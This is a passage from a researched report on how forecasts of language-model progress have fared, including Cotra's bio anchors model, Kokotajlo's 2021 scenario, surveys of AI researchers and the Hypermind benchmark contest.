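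4. By a scaling law based partly on Kaplan and colleagues' results, a network of that size would need about 22 trillion data points.
5. Each data point takes some amount of experience, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. It is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement.

For a language model, a data point can be a single word. For a model that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, it might be a ten-minute match that ends in a win or a loss. In evolution, it is an animal's whole life, which shows whether the animal reproduced. The training compute is then:

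operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of data points

This gives about 2 × 10^29 operations for a horizon of one second and about 8 × 10^32 for a horizon of one hour. Cotra considered horizons from a second to several years plausible, and called the choice of horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She divided the horizons into three ranges and added three anchors based on different calculations. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, assuming that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the brain of a small worm. The genome anchor is the computation needed to train a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) gives the following typical values and weights.

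| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights largely by judgement. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second for 32 years performs about 10^24 operations, less than Google used to train PaLM in 2022. Cotra raised that figure and gave it little weight, partly because models had always needed more practice than people to learn a task. She also reduced the probability of any amount of compute so cheap that someone would probably have paid for it already. People who expected transformative AI within a few years objected that this reduction nearly ruled out their view from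 the start.

The other half of the model estimated what developers could afford. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that algorithmic progress would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would start at about $1 billion and double about every two years, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. The result was a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

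In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing the work, Cotra warned that she had concentrated on the structure and that many of the numbers were still changing. The structure is useful because readers who disagree with a number can replace it and see the effect on the forecast. When Cotra removed algorithmic progress from her spreadsheet during the interview with Filan, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%.

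### What GPT-3 could add

Cotra finished most of the report in about July 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared. The model supported the scaling laws she was using, since loss kept falling as expected up to 175 billion parameters, and she thought this result was about as good as anyone could have hoped for. GPT-3 and the smaller models that companies were already using to complete code also made it plausible that short-horizon training could produce models that do useful work. Cotra guessed that such models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people do, including customer service and routine programming.

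But GPT-3 learned from feedback on single tokens, so it was poor evidence about the horizon. It couldn't show how much compute a model would need to learn a task when it takes hours to find out whether an attempt worked. Cotra suggested testing this with a puzzle game whose levels take good players an hour and give no score along the way. If a model learned the game with much less compute than its horizon implied, she would put more weight on the short-horizon anchor.

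Forecasters also could not tell from GPT-3 how large a transformative model had to be. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden found that his benchmark curves approached their maximum at about Cotra's median number of parameters, and took this as some evidence for her estimate. The agreement is weak support because his curves relied on an assumed shape, the benchmarks covered only short language tasks, and he was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea.

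The allowance for inefficient design had a similar weakness. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026), pointed out that Cotra had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These would have produced nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they gave little information about the algorithms of 2020. Cotra had seen part of this problem and told Filan that her argument was "kind of timeless", and that she had made the range wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress would not change the overall picture much.

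### Yudkowsky's objection and Cotra's revision

In late 2021 Yudkowsky rejected the whole bio anchors approach. According to Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of method that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. By analogy, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and this had little to do with doing the old things more efficiently. He added that if existing methods would only succeed in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

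Cotra agreed that breakthroughs might bring the date forward but did not think they were necessary. They therefore disagreed partly about what her calculation was for. It estimated when steady improvements to the methods of 2020 would be enough, which is closer to a latest date than a best guess. Epoch AI described training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route, which could make the answer a "soft upper bound". Cotra still used the median as her best guess, because she thought unforeseen obstacles could also cause delays.

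Nostalgebraist made a narrower criticism, that the model mostly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, any finite target eventually becomes affordable. He also mentioned in passing that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image recognition.

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her main reason was that a less capable model might be enough if it could automate most AI research, because it would speed up the development of everything else. Such a model might also need only short-horizon training, since code gives quick feedback and there is plenty of it to learn from.

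She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. By contrast, the Chinchilla results made her model's forecast more pessimistic. The report had assumed that data needs grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, but DeepMind found that they grow linearly. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 data points, over 250 times as many as the report assumed.

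A discovery that made training more efficient delayed the forecast because Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. A reader of the update argued that the size should change too. Animals can't easily double their lifetimes to get more data, so people may have evolved larger brains than a well-trained machine would need. If so, a smaller model trained on more text could match people.

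### Money and text

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) treats $1 billion as a natural limit on spending for a training run, noting that this was about what DeepMind spent in a year and within a factor of ten of everything invested in OpenAI. Google, which had $130 billion in cash and spent about $30 billion a year on research, could have paid for such a run. Cotra expected developers to spend much more, roughly $1 trillion on a single run by 2050. Critics told her both that this was too high and that it was too low.

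By 2023 training runs cost more than $100 million, and companies were soon building enormous data centres. But much of that computing power goes to experiments and to running models for customers, and final training runs have grown less than the size of the data centres suggests. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations. At the price Finnveden used in 2020, 10^26 operations would cost about $420 million, and hardware has become cheaper since, so these models probably stayed below his $1 billion line.

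Finnveden was less sure about text. Beyond the trillion or so tokens in the largest public web crawl, he looked for more in several places:

- Including languages other than English would only about double the supply.
- Google's search index might contain 10 to 100 times as much text as the crawl, though probably of lower quality.
- Google had scanned more than 40 million books, which at 90,000 words each would come to about 4 trillion words.
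- People had spoken roughly a trillion words on YouTube, and the video itself could add far more data if models could learn from it efficiently.
- Companies such as Google might use private email and documents.

He found no decisive argument that limits on data would stop progress, but would not have been shocked if worse data made training up to ten times as expensive. The question looked more urgent in 2022, when a reader of Cotra's update compared the report's 22 trillion data points with nostalgebraist's estimate that only about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available. Another reader replied that developers had not yet tried hard to use less data, and expected the problem to feel less pressing by 2025.

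The supply of text proved larger than 3.2 trillion tokens. Google reportedly used 3.6 trillion for PaLM 2 in 2023, and Meta said it had used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Even that is far less than a model of Cotra's median size would need under Chinchilla's ratio, so a developer training one on public text alone would probably have run out. No one has needed a model that large, because much smaller models became more capable than her framework suggested.

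### Which inputs were wrong

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived by December 2026, so her median of 2050 could still prove right. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* instead checks the inputs that led to it, using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra's forecasts for spending and for the price of compute were fairly close. She did not account for developers training their largest models for longer, which added somewhat to the compute. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was about 3.0.

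Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. According to Alexander, Cotra's inputs implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Faster growth brings forward the date when developers would reach the medium-horizon anchor, which requires about 10^11 times GPT-3's compute.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to reach the anchor | Date |
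|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 20 | 2040 |
| Cotra's, with algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 12 | 2032 |
| All corrected | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

This is simpler than the full model, in which growth slows and some anchors are much further away. Still, Crox got a similar answer from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, a more detailed successor to Cotra's. Its median was 2043 with Davidson's original inputs and 2030 with Epoch AI's.

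The mistaken estimate started from Hernandez and Brown's study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match the best model of 2012 fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. This is the source of the 16-month halving time. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but could not yet measure progress towards a model that didn't exist. Reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model might also require separate advances in language, vision and movement. These reasons were sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse, because even the unadjusted rate, a factor of 1.7 a year, was too low.

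Alexander's explanation is that methods improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the ways to save compute. Matching a 2012 score for classifying photographs was easy by 2019, while researchers were still using the best language models to attempt tasks that no earlier method could do with a reasonable amount of compute.

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and told Filan that it was probably the weakest of her forecasts about affordability. But she entered algorithmic progress as a single number for each year, while giving the training requirement a range of 22 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this in 2022 for making the model overconfident. A range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates a higher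 probability.

Alexander also says the horizon mattered less than it seemed, because removing every anchor except the middle one barely changes the forecast. He rules out the short-horizon anchor on the grounds that models can now do tasks that take people hours. This is less convincing, because Cotra's horizon measures the delay before a model gets feedback in training, which may be much shorter than the time people need for the tasks it later performs.

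Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The second judgement depends on what counts as a paradigm. Training models to reason at length was a large change, although developers applied it to models already trained to predict text.

### How fast methods improve

Even the corrected figure of 3.0 may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in less than five months. At that rate, the cost in the forum estimate for human-level text prediction would fall to $1 billion in 2025 instead of 2038. This comparison is only illustrative, because a method can raise test scores without improving text prediction.

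Other measurements are much lower. In Patel and Han's small experiments, the gains from better data and better designs multiply to about 1.9-fold a year. The gap may arise because some improvements help only large models and so don't show up in small experiments. Post-training also raises benchmark scores, but its effect isn't measured in a study of pretraining.

Kaplan's post supports the higher estimates. He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate a new model's compute, they attribute gains to compute that came from better methods. The same error would affect the figures in Alexander's retrospective, but correcting them would require the companies' records.

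This weakens the case for forecasting from compute alone. In 2020 compute looked like the best thing to track because it was easy to measure and had grown enormously, while measured algorithmic progress was modest. A forecaster who predicted the compute of 2026 perfectly, but assumed that methods would improve 1.3-fold a year, would have expected models to be about 5 times as efficient as in 2020. If methods improved threefold a year, models would be over 700 times as efficient, and at sixfold a year, more than 46,000 times.

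Compute still matters as methods improve, because researchers use it to test their ideas. Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If companies stopped buying chips, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, so a forecaster can't simply extend one trend while holding the other fixed.

### Kokotajlo's story of the future

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo instead wrote his forecast as a story, in an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He started from the present, guessed what would happen in the next year, and used each year as the starting point for the one after. He based the growth in model size partly on Cotra's work, but mostly asked what people would obviously try next with the technology they had. He discussed how his predictions turned out with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

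| Year | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Developers begin to combine models into "bureaucracies", in which models call on one another and check the work | Similar systems later became common as agent frameworks |
| 2023 | Excitement grows, training costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | OpenAI's yearly revenue rate passed $2 billion |
| 2024 | Models stop growing much, the chip shortage eases, America and China fight over chips, and AI propaganda spreads | Some larger models appeared, the shortage got worse, the chip dispute had begun in 2022, and propaganda spread much less than he feared |
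| 2025 | Developers make models run for longer before answering, and train agents on games such as Diplomacy | Developers did both kinds of thing, but trained agents mainly on mathematics, code and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and political groups use separate versions of the internet | Assistants arrived and even more people used chatbots, but the internet did not divide in this way |

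Kokotajlo thought reality had been closer to the story than he expected, and he had been lucky with some of the exact years. He was most pleased with the sequence, in which models that predict text were followed by chatbots, then by models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then by agents. A scaling law could not have predicted that sequence, because scaling laws don't describe how people will use a model.

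His clearest technical mistake was about games. He expected developers to combine language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, and had not considered how expensive it is for a model to process video or how little revenue a Minecraft companion would bring in. He also overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He denied that he generally expected too much change in the physical world, citing his prediction that there would be no self-driving cars. That prediction is weak evidence for him, since driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities.

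He basically accepted that he had been wrong about propaganda but was unsure by how much, because the people who run automated accounts don't publish their results. He suggested that technology companies had become less willing to take sides in politics than they seemed in 2021, a social change that a story based on the next obvious use of a technology could easily miss.

It is harder to say how much credit the method deserves. Kokotajlo admitted that many of his claims were not precise enough to score, and he was judging his own work with an interviewer who was already impressed by it. People also tend to return to old scenarios that came true and forget the others. Kokotajlo accepted that a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and recommended using stories alongside numerical forecasts. Writing a story forces the forecaster to ask whether each step makes sense, and can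 raise questions that a compute model leaves out, such as what chatbots will say when asked about their feelings.

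## Surveys of researchers

The long-range forecasts came from a handful of people who had written at length about the future of AI. Few other researchers published forecasts, so surveys are the main evidence of what the rest of the field expected.

### What language researchers thought of scaling

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) on 32 contested statements in May and June 2022, a few weeks after Google announced PaLM. One statement was that scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed, while respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would. This was the largest gap between actual and predicted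 agreement in the survey.

A researcher could reject the statement and still expect larger models to improve quickly, because a single important problem that needed a new method would make it false. Most respondents (57%) agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, which each could define as they liked. But other answers also showed limited enthusiasm for scale. About 72% thought the field focused too much on it, and half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory. The leading models have so far not used such representations.

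Researchers who doubted scaling outnumbered those who believed in it by about five to one in 2022, but someone who learned their views from papers and Twitter could easily have concluded that the field was evenly divided. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most researchers believed. Companies announced new models every few months, and doubters had nothing comparable to announce, which probably made belief in scale look more common than it was.

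The average guess of 47% is also roughly what people would give if they had no idea. Respondents chose among five ranges, such as 20–40%, and their guesses varied widely, so high and low guesses partly cancelled out. On other questions where opinion was one-sided, the average guess was also too close to the middle. For example, 82% wanted the field to learn more from neighbouring sciences, while the average guess was 53%. The gap is therefore good evidence that researchers didn't know what their colleagues thought about scale, but weaker evidence that most of them held a particular false belief about it. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error.

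The sample was small and unrepresentative. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Michael and colleagues reported on this group, which was about 5% of everyone who qualified. Almost three-quarters worked in academia, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. People who thought private companies had too much influence were also more likely to think the field focused too much on scale. Some answers may therefore reflect what respondents wanted the field to do as well as what they expected to work.

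### Milestones that language models have reached

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked researchers when they expected advances in AI. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group wrote to about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 replies between June and August 2022, a response rate of 17%. The questions were almost the same as in an earlier round in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the next round, in October 2023, which drew 2,778 replies from authors at six venues, a response rate of 15%.

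Respondents estimated when each task on a list would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median answers with his own judgments of when AI had reached each milestone. The table lists the milestones that language models had reached by mid-2023 and the main difficulty in judging each one.

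| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Year reached | What a judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Whether it counts if the model saw similar programs in training |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | Whether writing a sorting program counts as learning to sort |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with web access | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | How many invented answers to allow, and whether the model must look things up |
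| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | Who the expert is, and who compares the answers |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | What makes such an answer good |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | Whose grades count, and which plagiarism detectors |
| Explain a program's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | Whether a convincing but wrong explanation counts |

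Every median date from the 2022 survey was too late. The judges credited five of these milestones to ChatGPT, which came out within four months of the survey's end. Respondents had expected those five to take between 4 and 10 years. The median date for Python code was 2025, although Alexander thought that AI had managed it in 2021. Some respondents may have read the Python question as harder than it was because they assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That can't explain the errors on the five ChatGPT milestones, which no AI had reached when the survey closed.

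The size of the error depends on how strict the judge is. Early versions of ChatGPT often made things up, and the survey's two milestones for answering factual questions described a system that finds its answers on the internet. A strict judge might date those two milestones a year or two later, which would bring them closer to the forecasts. Stricter judging would make little difference for the milestones that respondents expected in 2031 and 2032.

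Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, agreed with Alexander that AI had reached six of these seven milestones, but did not agree that it could write the history essay. The difference may be due to timing, since GPT-4 came out the following month. Alexander was inconsistent about some tasks outside the table. For example, he listed human-level speech transcription as achieved in 2022 in one table and as not yet achieved in another.

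The 2016 forecasts look much better than those of 2022, although they were made before GPT-3. Across all 32 milestones, which included robotics and games, Alexander counted six that the 2016 respondents had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. Levermore gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents thought in terms of years from now rather than calendar dates. If a task sounds moderately hard, people say it is five or ten years away, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast for a milestone slipped by three years, half as much as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. This habit did no harm in 2016, because several of the moderately hard language tasks really were six or seven years away. By 2022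 those tasks were months away or already done, so the same answer was years too late.

The 2023 round added some harder tasks. The combined forecast gave AI at least an even chance by 2028 of being able to build from scratch a website that takes payments, or to download and fine-tune an open language model without help. Coding agents can now do both. Researchers expected solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take longest, with a forecast of 2050. OpenAI's models have already begun to solve important open problems. The survey specified that the AI would receive only a list of problems, so whether these results meet its exact wording depends on how much people helped. Even so, the forecast was more than two decades too late.

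### How far the answers moved

AI Impacts also asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2016 was a 50% chance of this by 2061. The date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The forecast date for human-level machines moved by one year over a period that included GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, and then by 13 years in the 14 months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. The average researcher in this group apparently didn't see GPT-3 as a reason to expect such machines much sooner. The arguments for scale and the published scaling laws were already available, but opinion moved only after researchers and the public could use a capable model themselves. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but this probably doesn't explain the change, because researchers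 from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents.

Forecasts for specific tasks moved less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Among respondents who answered with a number of years, estimates for simple Python code fell by about 2.5 years, those for school essays by about 1.2, and those for questions with no settled answer by about 5. Only the last change is clearly larger than chance would produce.

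### How the wording changed the answers

Grace and colleagues randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other estimated the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. This difference is larger than the shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

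The first round showed the same effect. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that respondents asked for a date typically put a 50% chance 40 years away, while those asked for the probability 40 years ahead typically said 30%. The effect is less consistent for narrower tasks. Levermore compared the two versions of the question for ten of them and found that asking for a probability led to later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier forecasts for two.

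Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The 2023 survey asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for this was 2116, almost 70 years later than for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ, but they suggest that respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations and not when asked about tasks, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about what would be feasible. Respondents had also considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, just before the question about occupations, which may have reminded them of difficulties.

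The headline dates also depend on the analysis. Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) points out that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve with two adjustable numbers to three answers from each person, so the curve often couldn't match all three. They entered answers of "never" as 100 million years.

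A change in the estimates between rounds is better evidence than any single date. AI Impacts used both versions of the question in each round and gave them equal weight, so the effect of wording should largely cancel out when rounds are compared. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

### Who replied and what they had at stake

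Surveying more people gives a more precise estimate of what the average respondent believes, but it doesn't make that belief more accurate. The 2023 respondents disagreed so much about most dates that few of them could have been right.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about samples of those who replied and those who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The number of citations made no significant difference to the dates people gave, so the shortage of highly cited authors may not matter much. The shortage of industry researchers is more worrying for a forecast about language models, because some of them had seen models that their companies had not yet released.

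The researchers described the topic vaguely in their invitations so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to reply, and they paid each respondent $50. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. This suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but also that most respondents had not thought about the question at length. The typical respondent spent 16 minutes on all the questions, and nobody would later score their answers or pay them less for being wrong. Forecasting tournaments try to give people more reason to be accurate by scoring their forecasts.

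### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mentions another round in 2024, with results still to come. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, began surveying a panel in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong measured record of prediction. Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether answers changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

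The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030, so their answers, like the guesses in the NLP survey, were predictions about colleagues' opinions. Someone who was certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid" could still have answered 23%. The institute corrected its wording after readers pointed out the error.

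The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that panellists in the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, expected AI to be somewhat more important by 2040 than in the wave nine months earlier. On a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the average forecast among those who took part in both waves rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

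The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming this happened, the median forecast was 2050. To qualify, a commercial system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. That is an easier target than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, for which AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had given a date of 2047. The later date doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic, because the panel included people from other fields and the question depended on what panellists would agree on.

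The panel also forecast the length of the software tasks that the best model could complete with 80% success, as estimated by the evaluator METR. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise from 1.5 hours was about 85% of the increase the median expert had expected.

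The median expert predicted that a model would manage eight-hour tasks in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts also expected the length of tasks that models could manage to grow 2.3-fold in the last eight months of 2026. Their two answers are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that growth by about the same factor again would take until 2030.

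## Scored forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasting contests, unlike the AI Impacts surveys, score each answer against the result and often pay people for accuracy. Since 2019, participants in several contests have forecast the best score an AI system would get on a benchmark by a given date. These contests are the most direct test of how well people could predict language model progress, although they cover only a few benchmarks and several hundred forecasters.

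### How to score a range of outcomes

A single forecast of next year's best score, such as 60%, will almost certainly be off by some amount, and it doesn't show how large an error the forecaster expected. Contests therefore ask for probabilities over the whole range of scores. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a score below 45%, 50% below 60% and 95% below 80%, her median is 60% and her 90% interval runs from 45% to 80%. The percentile of a result is the probability she gave to a score that low or lower, so a result of 80% would fall at her 95th percentile.

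A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many questions, about nine in ten results fall inside her 90% intervals. A single miss is weak evidence that she is poorly calibrated, because she should expect one in every ten questions. Two misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time if the questions were unrelated, but questions about AI usually are related, since one new model can raise the scores on several tests at once.

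A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative if her intervals are very wide, so contests use scoring rules that also reward precision. The logarithmic score divides the probability she gave the actual outcome by the probability it would have if all outcomes were equally likely, then takes the base-2 logarithm. If she put 40% on the ten-point range containing the result, on a 100-point scale, that is four times the even share of 10%, and she scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she had put 5% there, half the even share, she would score −1 bit. Her expected score is highest when she states the probabilities she believes.

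Overconfidence is sometimes detectable before anyone knows the answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for 90% intervals on how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The intervals were so narrow, and differed so much, that no answer could fall inside more than half of them.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score anyone would report on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's group had helped create two of them, MMLU and MATH. The other two test whether a program can recognise actions in short videos and whether it can correctly classify small pictures slightly altered to cause errors.

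| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the combined forecast's 90% interval. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, reports that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had not expected the record to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher beat the June 2022 forecast in December 2021, and Chinchilla set the final record in March 2022. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark, where the result was still inside the interval.

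Steinhardt had expected even less progress, and the forecast of about 52% on MATH for 2025 seemed surprisingly high to him when he first saw it. He believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did, but hardly any had written down a number. At least one person had told his group that the MATH dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving its problems.

### Where Minerva's 43 points came from

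Google's Minerva raised the MATH record from 6.9%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-2, to 50.3% in one step. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes further training three sizes of PaLM on 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and web pages containing formulas. Developers had often removed the formulas from earlier collections of web text when they stripped out the formatting.

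The prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so Minerva wrote out its steps before giving an answer. The researchers had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, and they tend to lead to different answers. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and gives any one wrong answer at most 10% of the time. A single attempt will usually fail, but the right answer will nearly always be the most common of the 64.

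| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text (Minerva) | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on the mathematical text added about 25 points to the largest model's score, and voting added about 17. Size alone did little, since PaLM, with 360 times as many parameters as the fine-tuned GPT-2, scored only 2 points more. But the other improvements helped larger models more. The mathematical text added 13 points to the smallest model's score and 25 to the largest's, although the largest was trained on less than a sixth as much of it. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing out the steps.

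Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, under the same conditions. It scored 19.1%, almost three times the published record of 6.9% and well above the contest forecast. The record had come to understate what models could do because nobody had published a good test of the newer ones. Any forecast that added a reasonable rate of progress to that record started too low.

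### Whether the contest was a fair test

Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made some intervals narrower than the forecasters wanted. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU interval would have contained the result. On MATH, he had not used the widest setting. He thought that even without the limit, his 95th percentile would very probably have been below the actual result of 50.3%.

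The timing was also unlucky, because Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If Google had waited until July, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecast for the following year was only 21%, which Minerva would have exceeded as soon as it was published. A later date would have changed the size of the error, but the forecasters had still underestimated how soon such a system would exist.

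Better pay and better software did not remove the error. The contest's prizes may have been too small to make people try hard, since each benchmark's $5,000 fund was shared among 60 to 70 contestants over four years, an average of about $20 per person for each yearly question. As a check, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and its members could draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher than the 50.3% Minerva had reached four years earlier.

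The forecasters might have done better by looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after publication. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Easy gains often remain on a test that few people have worked on, and the published MATH results in 2021 came from only a few models and methods. That was a good reason to give high scores more probability than the forecasters did, though it wouldn't have made 50% the most likely result.

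### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

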